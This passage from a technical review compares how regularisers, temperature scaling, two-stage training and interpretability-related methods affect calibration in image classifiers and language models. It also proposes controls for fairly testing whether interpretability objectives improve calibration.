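Weight decay restrains the growth of the logits by keeping the weights small, and focal loss does so by making easy cases count less in the loss. Label smoothing and mixup restrain it by changing the targets. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to 1 − ε + ε/K, where K is the number of classes. With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others, so the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(91), or about 4.5. Mixup blends two training examples and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 70% "cat" and 30% "dog".

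Thulasidasan and colleagues reported in *On Mixup Training* (2019) that mixup improves calibration, and they attribute much of the effect to the blended labels. A target split between two classes stops one logit from growing much larger than the rest.

### Regularised networks after temperature scaling

Wang and colleagues tested in 2021 whether regularised networks keep their advantage after recalibration. They trained a 32-layer network on three image datasets and a smaller network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, with cross-entropy alone and with each of three regularisers. These are the ECEs in percent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs:

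| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Before scaling, every regulariser had a lower ECE than plain cross-entropy on every dataset. After scaling, plain cross-entropy had the lower ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Judging by the standard deviations over five runs, nine of those 11 differences are significant at the 5% level, without a correction for multiple comparisons. The other two differences are below 0.1 points. In the remaining comparison, on 20 Newsgroups, the logit penalty had the lower ECE, but the difference falls just short of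 significance.

Label smoothing and the logit penalty changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. Focal loss reduced accuracy more, including a drop from 73% to 59% on 20 Newsgroups.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they used histogram binning instead of temperature scaling. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of the validation cases in the same bin. Plain cross-entropy again had the lowest ECE on all four datasets, although some of the differences were small.

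### Why the order reverses

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that regularisation removes information about which cases are hard. To illustrate with a made-up two-class example, suppose half of the test cases are easy and half are hard. A plain network and a regularised network both get 98% of the easy cases and 72% of the hard cases right. The plain network's logits are four times too large, while the regularised network gives easy and hard cases similar logits of 2.2 and 1.5.

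| Network | Confidence, easy cases | Confidence, hard cases | ECE | Best temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.139 | 4 | 0 |
| Regularised | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.089 | 0.96 | 0.089 |

Before temperature scaling, the regularised network has the lower ECE because its average confidence, 86%, is close to its accuracy of 85%. But it is underconfident on easy cases and overconfident on hard ones, and no single temperature can correct both errors. The plain network is far too confident, but its logits are all too large by the same factor, so dividing them by 4 calibrates it.

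The real networks behaved similarly. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with label smoothing or the logit penalty remained overconfident on their least certain predictions after scaling, even though their average confidence was about right. Wang and colleagues also recorded when each network learned each training image, meaning the epoch after which it always classified the image correctly. Networks usually learn hard images later. With plain cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and partly reflected this order, but with label smoothing or the logit penalty, they fell in a narrow range that barely distinguished images learned early from those learned late.

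Wang and colleagues chose each regulariser's strength by its test ECE before temperature scaling. The unscaled results are therefore too favourable to the regularisers, and a different strength might have done better after scaling. They partly addressed this by trying five strengths of label smoothing, each with the temperature that worked best on the test data. Stronger smoothing generally led to a higher ECE after scaling.

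They also tried the opposite of regularisation with an inverse focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy of each case by (1 + p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Cases with a high p therefore count for more. This loss made the networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did not help on every dataset. On 20 Newsgroups, which had the least training data, mild focal loss worked best.

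### Mixup and weight decay

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, repeated the comparison for mixup with four image datasets, four network sizes and three mixing strengths, averaging each result over three runs. Before temperature scaling, mixup had a lower ECE than ordinary training in 29 of the 48 comparisons. After scaling, it had a higher ECE in 39.

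Strong mixup reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, from 20.7% to 5.0%. After temperature scaling, however, the ECE was higher with mixup (2.3%) than with ordinary training (1.4%). The clearest exception was the mildest mixing on CIFAR-100, which lowered the ECE after scaling for all four networks, from 2.6% to 1.4% for the 110-layer network. A small amount of regularisation can therefore improve calibration beyond what temperature scaling achieves alone.

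To find the cause of the harm, Wang and colleagues tested blending images and blending labels separately. Blending only the labels led to much higher ECEs after scaling. Blending only the images, or only images of the same class, avoided this but lost mixup's advantage in accuracy. The harm therefore seems to come from the softened targets. Interpretability objectives that perturb activations but keep the original labels, as fine-tuning for concept interventions does, may not have the same drawback.

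Weight decay follows a similar pattern. In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. As weight decay increased, the ECE before scaling fell and then rose, while the ECE after scaling kept rising. Scaling still lowered the ECE at almost every setting. Stronger weight decay also tended to make the networks more accurate, so a developer may have to choose between accuracy and calibration.

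Wang and Zhang traced part of the problem to the last few layers. They froze trained networks, fitted a linear classifier to the activations at different depths, and recalibrated each classifier. The ECE after recalibration first fell with depth, then rose sharply near the output, where accuracy hardly improved. They suggest that these last layers discard too much information about the input. An interpretability objective that compresses activations into a few concepts could have the same effect, and measuring ECE only before recalibration would not reveal it.

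### Refine, then calibrate

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues divide a proper loss into calibration error, which the best recalibration would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. They argue that training should aim only to reduce refinement error, because recalibration afterwards can correct the calibration error.

Their method fits a temperature after each epoch and records the validation loss with that temperature applied. It keeps the network from the epoch where this loss is lowest and recalibrates it at the end. Across several architectures and types of data, the method gave a lower test loss than the usual practice of stopping when the unscaled validation loss is lowest.

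They recommend the same measure for choosing other settings, which could include the weight λ of an interpretability term. Researchers who choose λ by the unscaled loss may pick a value mainly because it lowers confidence by about the right amount. Using the scaled loss would remove most of the advantage such a value has.

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) also gives reasons not to leave calibration until after training. It shows that temperature scaling performs poorly when classes overlap, and that a loss similar to mixup can avoid the problem. Even the best classifier is often wrong where classes overlap, though it can be nearly certain elsewhere. A network that has memorised its training data may be almost equally confident in both regions, and a single temperature cannot lower its confidence in one without lowering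 it in the other.

In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) object that recalibration requires extra labelled data, which may be scarce. They add that recalibration leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it does not help someone who wants to train a calibrated network for another task. However, they acknowledge that nobody has established whether starting from a calibrated network makes a difference.

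The objection about data is weak against methods that fine-tune on held-out labelled cases, because one could fit a temperature on the same cases. Fitting it may take very few of them. In the 2021 study, Wang and colleagues obtained low ECEs with a small validation set.

### Losses aimed at calibration

Another comparison is with losses that target calibration directly. Ordinary ECE cannot serve as a training loss because a small change in confidence usually leaves a case in the same bin, so the bins give training no useful gradient. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, solved this by letting each case belong partly to every bin. Its share in a bin is proportional to

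exp(−(confidence − centre of the bin)² / T)

where a smaller T makes the bins more like ordinary ones. They also adapted an existing loss, AvUC, which penalises predictions that are correct but uncertain or wrong but certain. They added these terms to cross-entropy or focal loss and trained each network ten times. They used the version of ECE based on squared gaps, which tends to give higher values. The results for CIFAR-100 were, in percent:

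| Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.7 | 9.10 | 5.36 |
| Focal loss | 78.3 | 4.66 | 6.47 |
| Focal loss + soft-binned ECE | 78.6 | 2.30 | 5.16 |
| Focal loss + soft AvUC | 78.1 | 1.57 | 4.15 |

Soft AvUC with focal loss reduced ECE by 82% compared with cross-entropy, while accuracy fell by 0.7% in relative terms. Its ECE was also 70% lower than with cross-entropy and temperature scaling. A training loss can therefore improve calibration more than recalibration does, at least when it targets calibration explicitly.

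The advantage was much smaller on ImageNet, where cross-entropy with temperature scaling had an ECE of 2.17% and the best combination of a soft objective and scaling had 1.92%. The soft objectives also had more settings to tune, and Karandikar and colleagues reported the runs with the lowest ECE among those with nearly the best accuracy.

Temperature scaling made calibration worse for three of the four losses in the table. The temperature that minimises cross-entropy may not minimise ECE. Choosing the temperature to minimise soft-binned ECE instead worked better in most cases. A developer can leave a network unscaled if scaling raises its ECE on held-out data, so a fair comparison has to include both the scaled and unscaled networks.

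On both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy before scaling and a higher ECE after it. These results support the 2021 finding by a separate research group.

Karandikar and colleagues also tested networks on corrupted images, such as blurred ones. A temperature fitted on clean images was less effective on these, and networks trained for calibration did better than cross-entropy with temperature scaling. On corrupted CIFAR images, focal loss also did better than the soft objectives. A training objective could therefore be more useful than recalibration when the data differ from the training set.

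### Auxiliary losses in VOLTA

Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, examined whether extra loss terms improve calibration without targeting it directly. VOLTA passes features from a frozen, pre-trained image network through a small trainable encoder, then compares the result with a learned prototype for each class. The original design had four auxiliary losses, including ones that pushed the prototypes apart or pulled images of the same class together. The simplified version uses only cross-entropy and temperature scaling.

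On CIFAR-10, the simplified version had an ECE of 0.0098 ± 0.0030 over three seeds, compared with 0.0268 for an ordinary network with temperature scaling. The comparison is uneven because VOLTA used features from a network pre-trained on 1.28 million images, while the ordinary network learned from CIFAR-10 alone.

Ray and Srivastava then removed one component at a time. They credit the encoder's depth and temperature scaling for the good calibration, and conclude that the auxiliary losses are unnecessary:

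| Version | ECE | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full model in this experiment | 0.0244 | – |
| Without the margin loss | 0.0225 | 0.48 |
| Without the reconstruction loss | 0.0235 | 0.72 |
| Without the diversity loss | 0.0232 | 0.63 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 0.0238 | above 0.69 |
| Shallower encoder | 0.0324 | 0.051 |
| No temperature scaling of any kind | 0.0385 | 0.079 |
| No adaptive temperature | 0.0072 | 0.011 |

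Three seeds are too few to establish much of this. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.002 to 0.017. If each version varies between seeds by 0.003, as the main result does, a difference has to exceed about 0.007 to be significant at the 5% level. The differences for the auxiliary losses are all below 0.002. This is evidence against large effects, but the experiment could easily miss one of 0.004. The evidence for the encoder and temperature scaling is only suggestive, since neither change in ECE is significant at the 5% level.

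The only significant change in ECE goes against the paper's conclusion. The version without an adaptive temperature, which Ray and Srivastava describe as lacking the adjustment after training, had the lowest ECE. The full model's ECE of 0.0244 is also more than twice the main result, a gap larger than most of the effects under study. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the full model includes the auxiliary losses.

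### Retraining only the output layers

Two-stage training comes closer to the set-up of the concept intervention study, because it freezes the earlier layers and trains only the later ones. Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, tested it on image classifiers without using any concepts:

1. Train the whole network with cross-entropy.
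2. Freeze the layers that extract features.
3. Replace the output layers with new ones that have random weights.
4. Train the new layers with cross-entropy on the same training data.

The ECEs, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Original network | Temperature scaling | New output layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.88 | 4.40 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.74 | 15.24 | 7.07 |
| SVHN | 3.48 | 1.88 | 0.43 |

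Retraining the output layers can by itself improve calibration a great deal, with almost no change in accuracy. New data cannot explain the improvement because both stages used the same training set. The different design of the new layers does not explain it either, since a network with that design trained in a single stage on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 6.74%.

One likely reason is that the second stage gave the new logits little time to grow. On average, the validation loss was lowest after little more than one epoch, and the weights from that point were kept. Jordahn and Olmos argue that the method is more than a regulariser because it also lowered the training loss, from 0.104 to 0.057 on CIFAR-10. But temperature scaling lowered the same loss to 0.063, so smaller logits could account for most of the drop.

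The results look stronger than they are for two reasons. Jordahn and Olmos trained only one original network per dataset and repeated only the second stage ten times, so the results do not show how much the benefit varies between original networks. The main results also use the best of six widths for the new layers. On CIFAR-10, the ECE ranged from 2.1% to 4.0% for five of the widths and was 7.4% for the narrowest.

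The temperature-scaled baseline seems weak too. Karandikar and colleagues used the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and reached an ECE of 1.95% with temperature scaling, although they trained it differently. Jordahn and Olmos do not report the retrained networks' ECE after temperature scaling, which would show whether retraining does more than shrink the logits.

The method did not help a pre-trained network that was already well calibrated. After fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, this network had an ECE of 2.19%, and replacing its output layers raised the ECE to 3.47%.

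In Laguna and colleagues' study, the closest match to two-stage training is the post hoc concept bottleneck model, which also puts new output layers on top of frozen earlier ones. Their fine-tuning for interventions is less similar because it kept the existing later layers and trained them for much longer.

### Controls for a fair test

A study that credits an interpretability objective with better calibration needs the following controls:

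- **Plain fine-tuning:** A second copy of each starting network trains with the ordinary prediction loss on the same cases, with the same layers frozen and the same number of passes. If the objective reduces the weight of the prediction loss, the plain version should use the same reduced weight.
- **An ordinary regulariser:** A third copy trains with label smoothing or weight decay, to show whether any restraint on confidence would do as well.
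- **Shuffled concepts or explanations:** Another copy trains with each case's concept labels replaced by those of a randomly chosen case. Moving the whole set of labels together preserves how often concepts occur and how they relate to each other, but breaks their link to the input. For human rationales, the equivalent is to mark the same number of words at random.
- **The same labelled data:** Every method has access to the same cases, including those for fitting a temperature. Those cases should be separate from the ones used for fine-tuning, because a network that has memorised them would make the best temperature look too low.
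- **The same tuning budget:** Every method gets the same number of trial settings, and researchers choose among them on validation data by the loss after temperature scaling.
- **Enough separately trained networks:** Each seed starts from a new original network. If the paired improvements have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, it takes about 20 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.2 points.
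- **Results before and after temperature scaling:** For each method, the study reports ECE, a proper score and accuracy in both conditions, ideally on shifted data as well.

Concepts are often related to the class label, so shuffling them across all images also removes useful information about the class. Shuffling them only among images of the same class keeps that information while breaking the link to the individual image. If real concepts improve calibration more than concepts shuffled within a class, the extra improvement depends on concepts that describe the particular image.

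If an objective beats plain fine-tuning only before temperature scaling, it has mostly made the same correction that scaling would make, which may still help someone who has no data for recalibration. If it also does better after scaling, it has improved something that a single temperature cannot. If it does better before scaling but worse afterwards, as label smoothing did on CIFAR-10, a developer who plans to recalibrate would get better probabilities without it.

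## Evidence from language models

Most of the networks discussed so far, including BERT and RoBERTa in the CME experiments, choose from a fixed set of classes, so softmax gives their confidence directly. Larger language models write their answers as text, so researchers have to decide what counts as the model's confidence.

### Three forms of confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers derive confidence in an answer in three main ways:

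- Token probabilities: the probability the model gives to an answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice question.
- Stated confidence: a number the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, usually from 0 to 100.
- Agreement between samples: the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree.

A model's confidence in an answer can differ widely depending on whether it is measured by token probability or by agreement across repeated attempts at the same question. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It reaches answer A in seven of ten attempts and answer B in the other three, and each time it assigns its conclusion a token probability of 99%. Its confidence in A is then 99% by token probability but 70% by agreement. If answers like this are right 70% of the time, only the second figure is calibrated.

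Agreement among sampled answers can be overconfident even when token probabilities are calibrated. If a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and each is right half the time, the more common answer in ten samples still gets 62% of the votes on average.

A method that improves the calibration of token probabilities may not improve the calibration of confidence that a model states in its output. Temperature scaling changes token probabilities in a known way, but a stated confidence of "90" is itself generated text, and a higher temperature makes it more variable without necessarily making it lower.

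### What ordinary fine-tuning does

The tendency of fine-tuning to make well-calibrated pre-trained models less calibrated also affects stated confidence, as Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, report. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on three tasks and then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The Brier score here applies to the stated confidence and is multiplied by 100:

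| Fine-tuning task | Change in accuracy, standard | Change in Brier score, standard | With weight penalty | With FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented authors | −13.9 | +14.7 | +13.6 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry questions | −5.9 | +1.4 | +6.7 | +2.6 |
| Instructions in Galician | −7.8 | +6.2 | +5.7 | +3.3 |

The weight penalty keeps the weights close to their original values. FINCH, the method Prashant and colleagues propose, leaves the loss unchanged but lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. On two of the three tasks, the learning rate had a larger effect than the regulariser, which is another reason to match learning rates when testing an interpretability objective.

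Much of the 14.7-point increase may come from lost knowledge. If a model's confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy falls by 13.9 points, its Brier score rises by 11.1 points. Its calibration gets worse only because its confidence did not fall with its accuracy.

The smaller changes are less reliable. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so a change of one or two points could be due to chance, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across seeds. For Galician, the TruthfulQA, Brier and hallucination results for standard fine-tuning are identical to those for another method, FLOW, which suggests a copying error.

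*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines token probabilities and agreement between samples. It covers 12 confidence scores, six models and three tasks (translation, question answering and maths), for a total of 216 combinations. After fine-tuning, the scores got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. From one epoch to the next, they fell by as much as 0.290 on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than chance.

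This measure, which the study calls calibration, tests only whether better outputs get higher confidence. Halving every confidence would not change it, so it measures discrimination in this report's terms.

The nearly even split between better and worse may also be an artefact. For every model and task, average token probability and average token entropy changed in opposite directions by similar amounts, such as +0.209 and −0.208 for BART on translation. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so high entropy means low confidence. The study seems to have treated high entropy as high confidence, in which case the same change would count as an improvement on one measure and a deterioration on the other. Judged by average token probability alone, 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task improved, and four of the five that got worse were on maths.

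This problem does not affect the study's evidence on rising confidence. When BART was fine-tuned for question answering, token probabilities rose from one epoch to the next for an average of 55% of answers, but fewer than a fifth of those answers also improved. Logits growing during training would produce this pattern.

### Training on written rationales

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, ran the closest test of explanation-based training in language models. On each of 18 datasets, they fine-tuned one version of LLaMA-2-7B to give only the answer and another to write a rationale, meaning short step-by-step reasoning, before the answer. The datasets covered maths, common sense, sentiment, paraphrase and other language tasks.

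GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that led to the correct answer. Each training set had 20,000 examples, and both versions used the same training settings. At test time, each model answered every question ten times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that matched the most common one.

Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on all four maths datasets. ECE was lower with rationales on 12 datasets. These are the five with the largest improvements, in percent:

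| Dataset | Before fine-tuning, answer only | Before fine-tuning, with rationale | Fine-tuned on answers | Fine-tuned on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 18.0 | 8.2 | 58.1 | 3.7 |
| MultiArith (maths) | 21.5 | 25.1 | 61.2 | 5.7 |
| ASDiv (maths) | 7.7 | 5.4 | 50.1 | 6.3 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 8.2 | 3.9 | 52.5 | 4.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 5.7 | 10.0 | 31.3 | 9.6 |

Rationales reduced average ECE on these five datasets from 50.6% to 5.9%, but had a smaller effect on the other 13. Most of the improvement is also relative to a model that fine-tuning had made much less well calibrated. Compared with the original model prompted to write rationales, rationale training clearly lowered ECE only on GSM8K and MultiArith.

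Higher accuracy explains most of the calibration improvement on GSM8K. Rationales raised accuracy by 50.9 points and lowered ECE by 54.4. If the answer-only model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was 58.1 points above its accuracy. The rationale model's average confidence was within 3.7 points of its accuracy, so in that case average confidence fell by only 4 to 11 points.

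Across all 18 datasets, Zhu and colleagues fitted the line

reduction in ECE = 0.75 × increase in accuracy + 4.6 percentage points

The correlation is 0.97, although the four maths datasets strongly influence it because their gains are very large. Some of the benefit does not come from accuracy. The line predicts a 4.6-point reduction in ECE even when accuracy does not change, and at least five datasets had better calibration despite lower accuracy, since accuracy fell on 11 datasets and ECE improved on 12.

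Zhu and colleagues suggest that rationales reduce how much training rewards overconfidence, because the answer is only a small part of a long text and raising its probability lowers the total loss less. Another possibility is that their confidence measure favours rationales. Ten rationales can lead to different answers even if the model gives its answer a probability near 1 at the end of each, which lowers the agreement among the answers. Also reporting the token probability of the final answer would help separate these explanations.

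Both versions learned from the same questions, so new data cannot explain the difference, and the pattern also appeared in three other models on six datasets. But the study does not report how results vary across seeds, and it does not try temperature scaling. After a search over learning rates and numbers of epochs, the ECE improvement on GSM8K shrank from 54.4 to 39.4 points, while the accuracy gain stayed at 50.9.

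In a control similar to shuffling concept labels, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales in three datasets with meaningless placeholder tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to the level of the answer-only model, so the rationales' content, not their length, had lowered accuracy. They did not run this control on the maths datasets, where it could have shown whether the content also caused the better calibration.

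It is also debatable whether this counts as training for interpretability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that written reasoning can be plausible without being tied to the computation behind the answer. Zhu and colleagues did find a link between the reasoning and the answer. They examined 100 questions that only the rationale model got wrong, and the answer contradicted the reasoning in just two. In most of the others, the reasoning was illogical, off topic or trivial. But the training rewards reasoning that precedes a correct answer, and has no term that rewards an accurate account of the network's computation.

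### Correcting confidence from activations

Interpretability methods can also help diagnose or correct a trained language model's confidence. Unlike an interpretability objective, these methods do not train the model to be easier to understand.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained a probe to predict errors in a model's answer probabilities. For each option in a multiple-choice question, the target is

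1 − p if the option is correct, and −p if it is wrong

where p is the probability the model gives that option. The probe reads the activations from one layer while the model processes the option. CORAL then adds the predicted errors to the probabilities, after shifting them so that they sum to zero.

Suppose a model assigns four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the predicted errors are −20, +30, −5 and −5 points. Adding these gives corrected probabilities of 40%, 50%, 5% and 5%, so the model's answer changes from the first option to the second, which temperature scaling could not do. Miao and colleagues call the method steering, but it doesn't change the model's activations or weights.

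They tested the method on three models with about seven billion parameters. For Mistral-7B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2% and ECE fell from 18.5% to 3.3%. On the reading test RACE, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 74.9%, but ECE barely changed (3.2% to 3.1%). The method also worked on tests the probe had not been trained on. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, Mistral's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 73.5% and its ECE fell from 8.6% to 3.7%.

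The main results do not include temperature scaling, which could have used the same 8,400 to 10,000 labelled questions and might have achieved much of the reduction in ECE on MMLU. The probe is also trained on correctness labels with a squared-error loss, which targets the Brier score directly, so better calibration is an aim of the training rather than a side effect.

Miao and colleagues also looked for individual features that control calibration. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often find such features easier to interpret than single neurons. Removing each of 300 selected features in turn changed ECE by an average of only 0.0125 percentage points. Steering the model with the 128 most promising features together slightly worsened both accuracy and ECE.

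They conclude that information about correctness is spread across many features. However, their autoencoders had at least 16,000 features, and removing one may have little effect if others carry the same information. The result does show that the probe's success didn't depend on finding a few understandable features.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons do have a large effect on confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which appear in the last layer of several language models. They work as follows:

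1. The neuron adds a large value to the model's final activations, in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits.
2. The next step, layer normalisation, rescales the activations to a standard size. Because the neuron has made the total larger, everything else shrinks.
3. All the logits therefore shrink by about the same factor, which lowers the confidence but rarely changes the predicted token.

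For example, suppose the part of the activations that determines the logits has length 3, and the neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so after rescaling, the logits are 60% as large. This is equivalent to a temperature of 1.67 and would lower the confidence in the otter example from 0.67 to 0.54. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, the adjustment can differ from token to token.

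Stolfo and colleagues tested one such neuron in GPT-2 Small on passages of repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses on confident mistakes.

They also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies. Their main experiments measure entropy and loss, not ECE, so they show how a model adjusts its confidence but not how well calibrated it becomes.

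These entropy neurons developed in ordinary training, without an interpretability objective. But an objective that simplifies a network by removing neurons with little direct effect on the logits might remove them, and make the model more confident without changing most of its predictions.

### Training for calibration itself

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, directly trained models to make their outputs follow a requested distribution. For example, if a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up about 10% of the time. This is a different sense of calibration from the usual one, which CALM aims for.

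In one study, researchers fine-tuned 12 models on requests for random numbers from 24 kinds of distribution. One version trained the models on the correct probability of each next token, and the other on samples from the distribution. On 12 kinds of distribution left out of training, both versions typically reduced the error by a factor of two to four. Changing the sampling temperature of the original models could not match this, because no single temperature gave both valid numbers and the right distribution.

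The training also made other responses more varied. When Qwen3-14B repeatedly answered requests such as naming a random city, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to as much as 49%.

However, the training also lowered some ability scores, which measuring calibration alone would not have shown. Scores on the maths test GSM8K fell substantially, and for eight of the 12 models the original version had the best overall score on a set of general ability tests. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.463 to 0.332 with the first version of the training, though some larger models improved. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have harmed performance on tasks that need it.

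### Language models trained for interpretability

A limited search found no 2026 studies that train a language model for interpretability and also report its calibration. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) comes close, but it concerns the calibration of explanations from models trained to explain another model's activations, not that of the other model's predictions.

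Madsen and colleagues have probably come closest to building the model such a study would need. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and passes its predictions through a layer of concepts. An automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. A second channel carries information the concepts do not cover, so the design is looser than that of a strict concept bottleneck model.

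Their main results concern loss, benchmark performance and the quality of the concepts. Adding the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Neither result shows how well calibrated the model is. In terms of the proper-loss theorem, a small difference in loss between two models doesn't show whether a simple adjustment would substantially reduce either model's loss.

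Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power, to study the effect of scale. Researchers could use these models to test how an interpretability objective affects calibration in language models, without training new models, by measuring the calibration of their token probabilities before and after temperature scaling.
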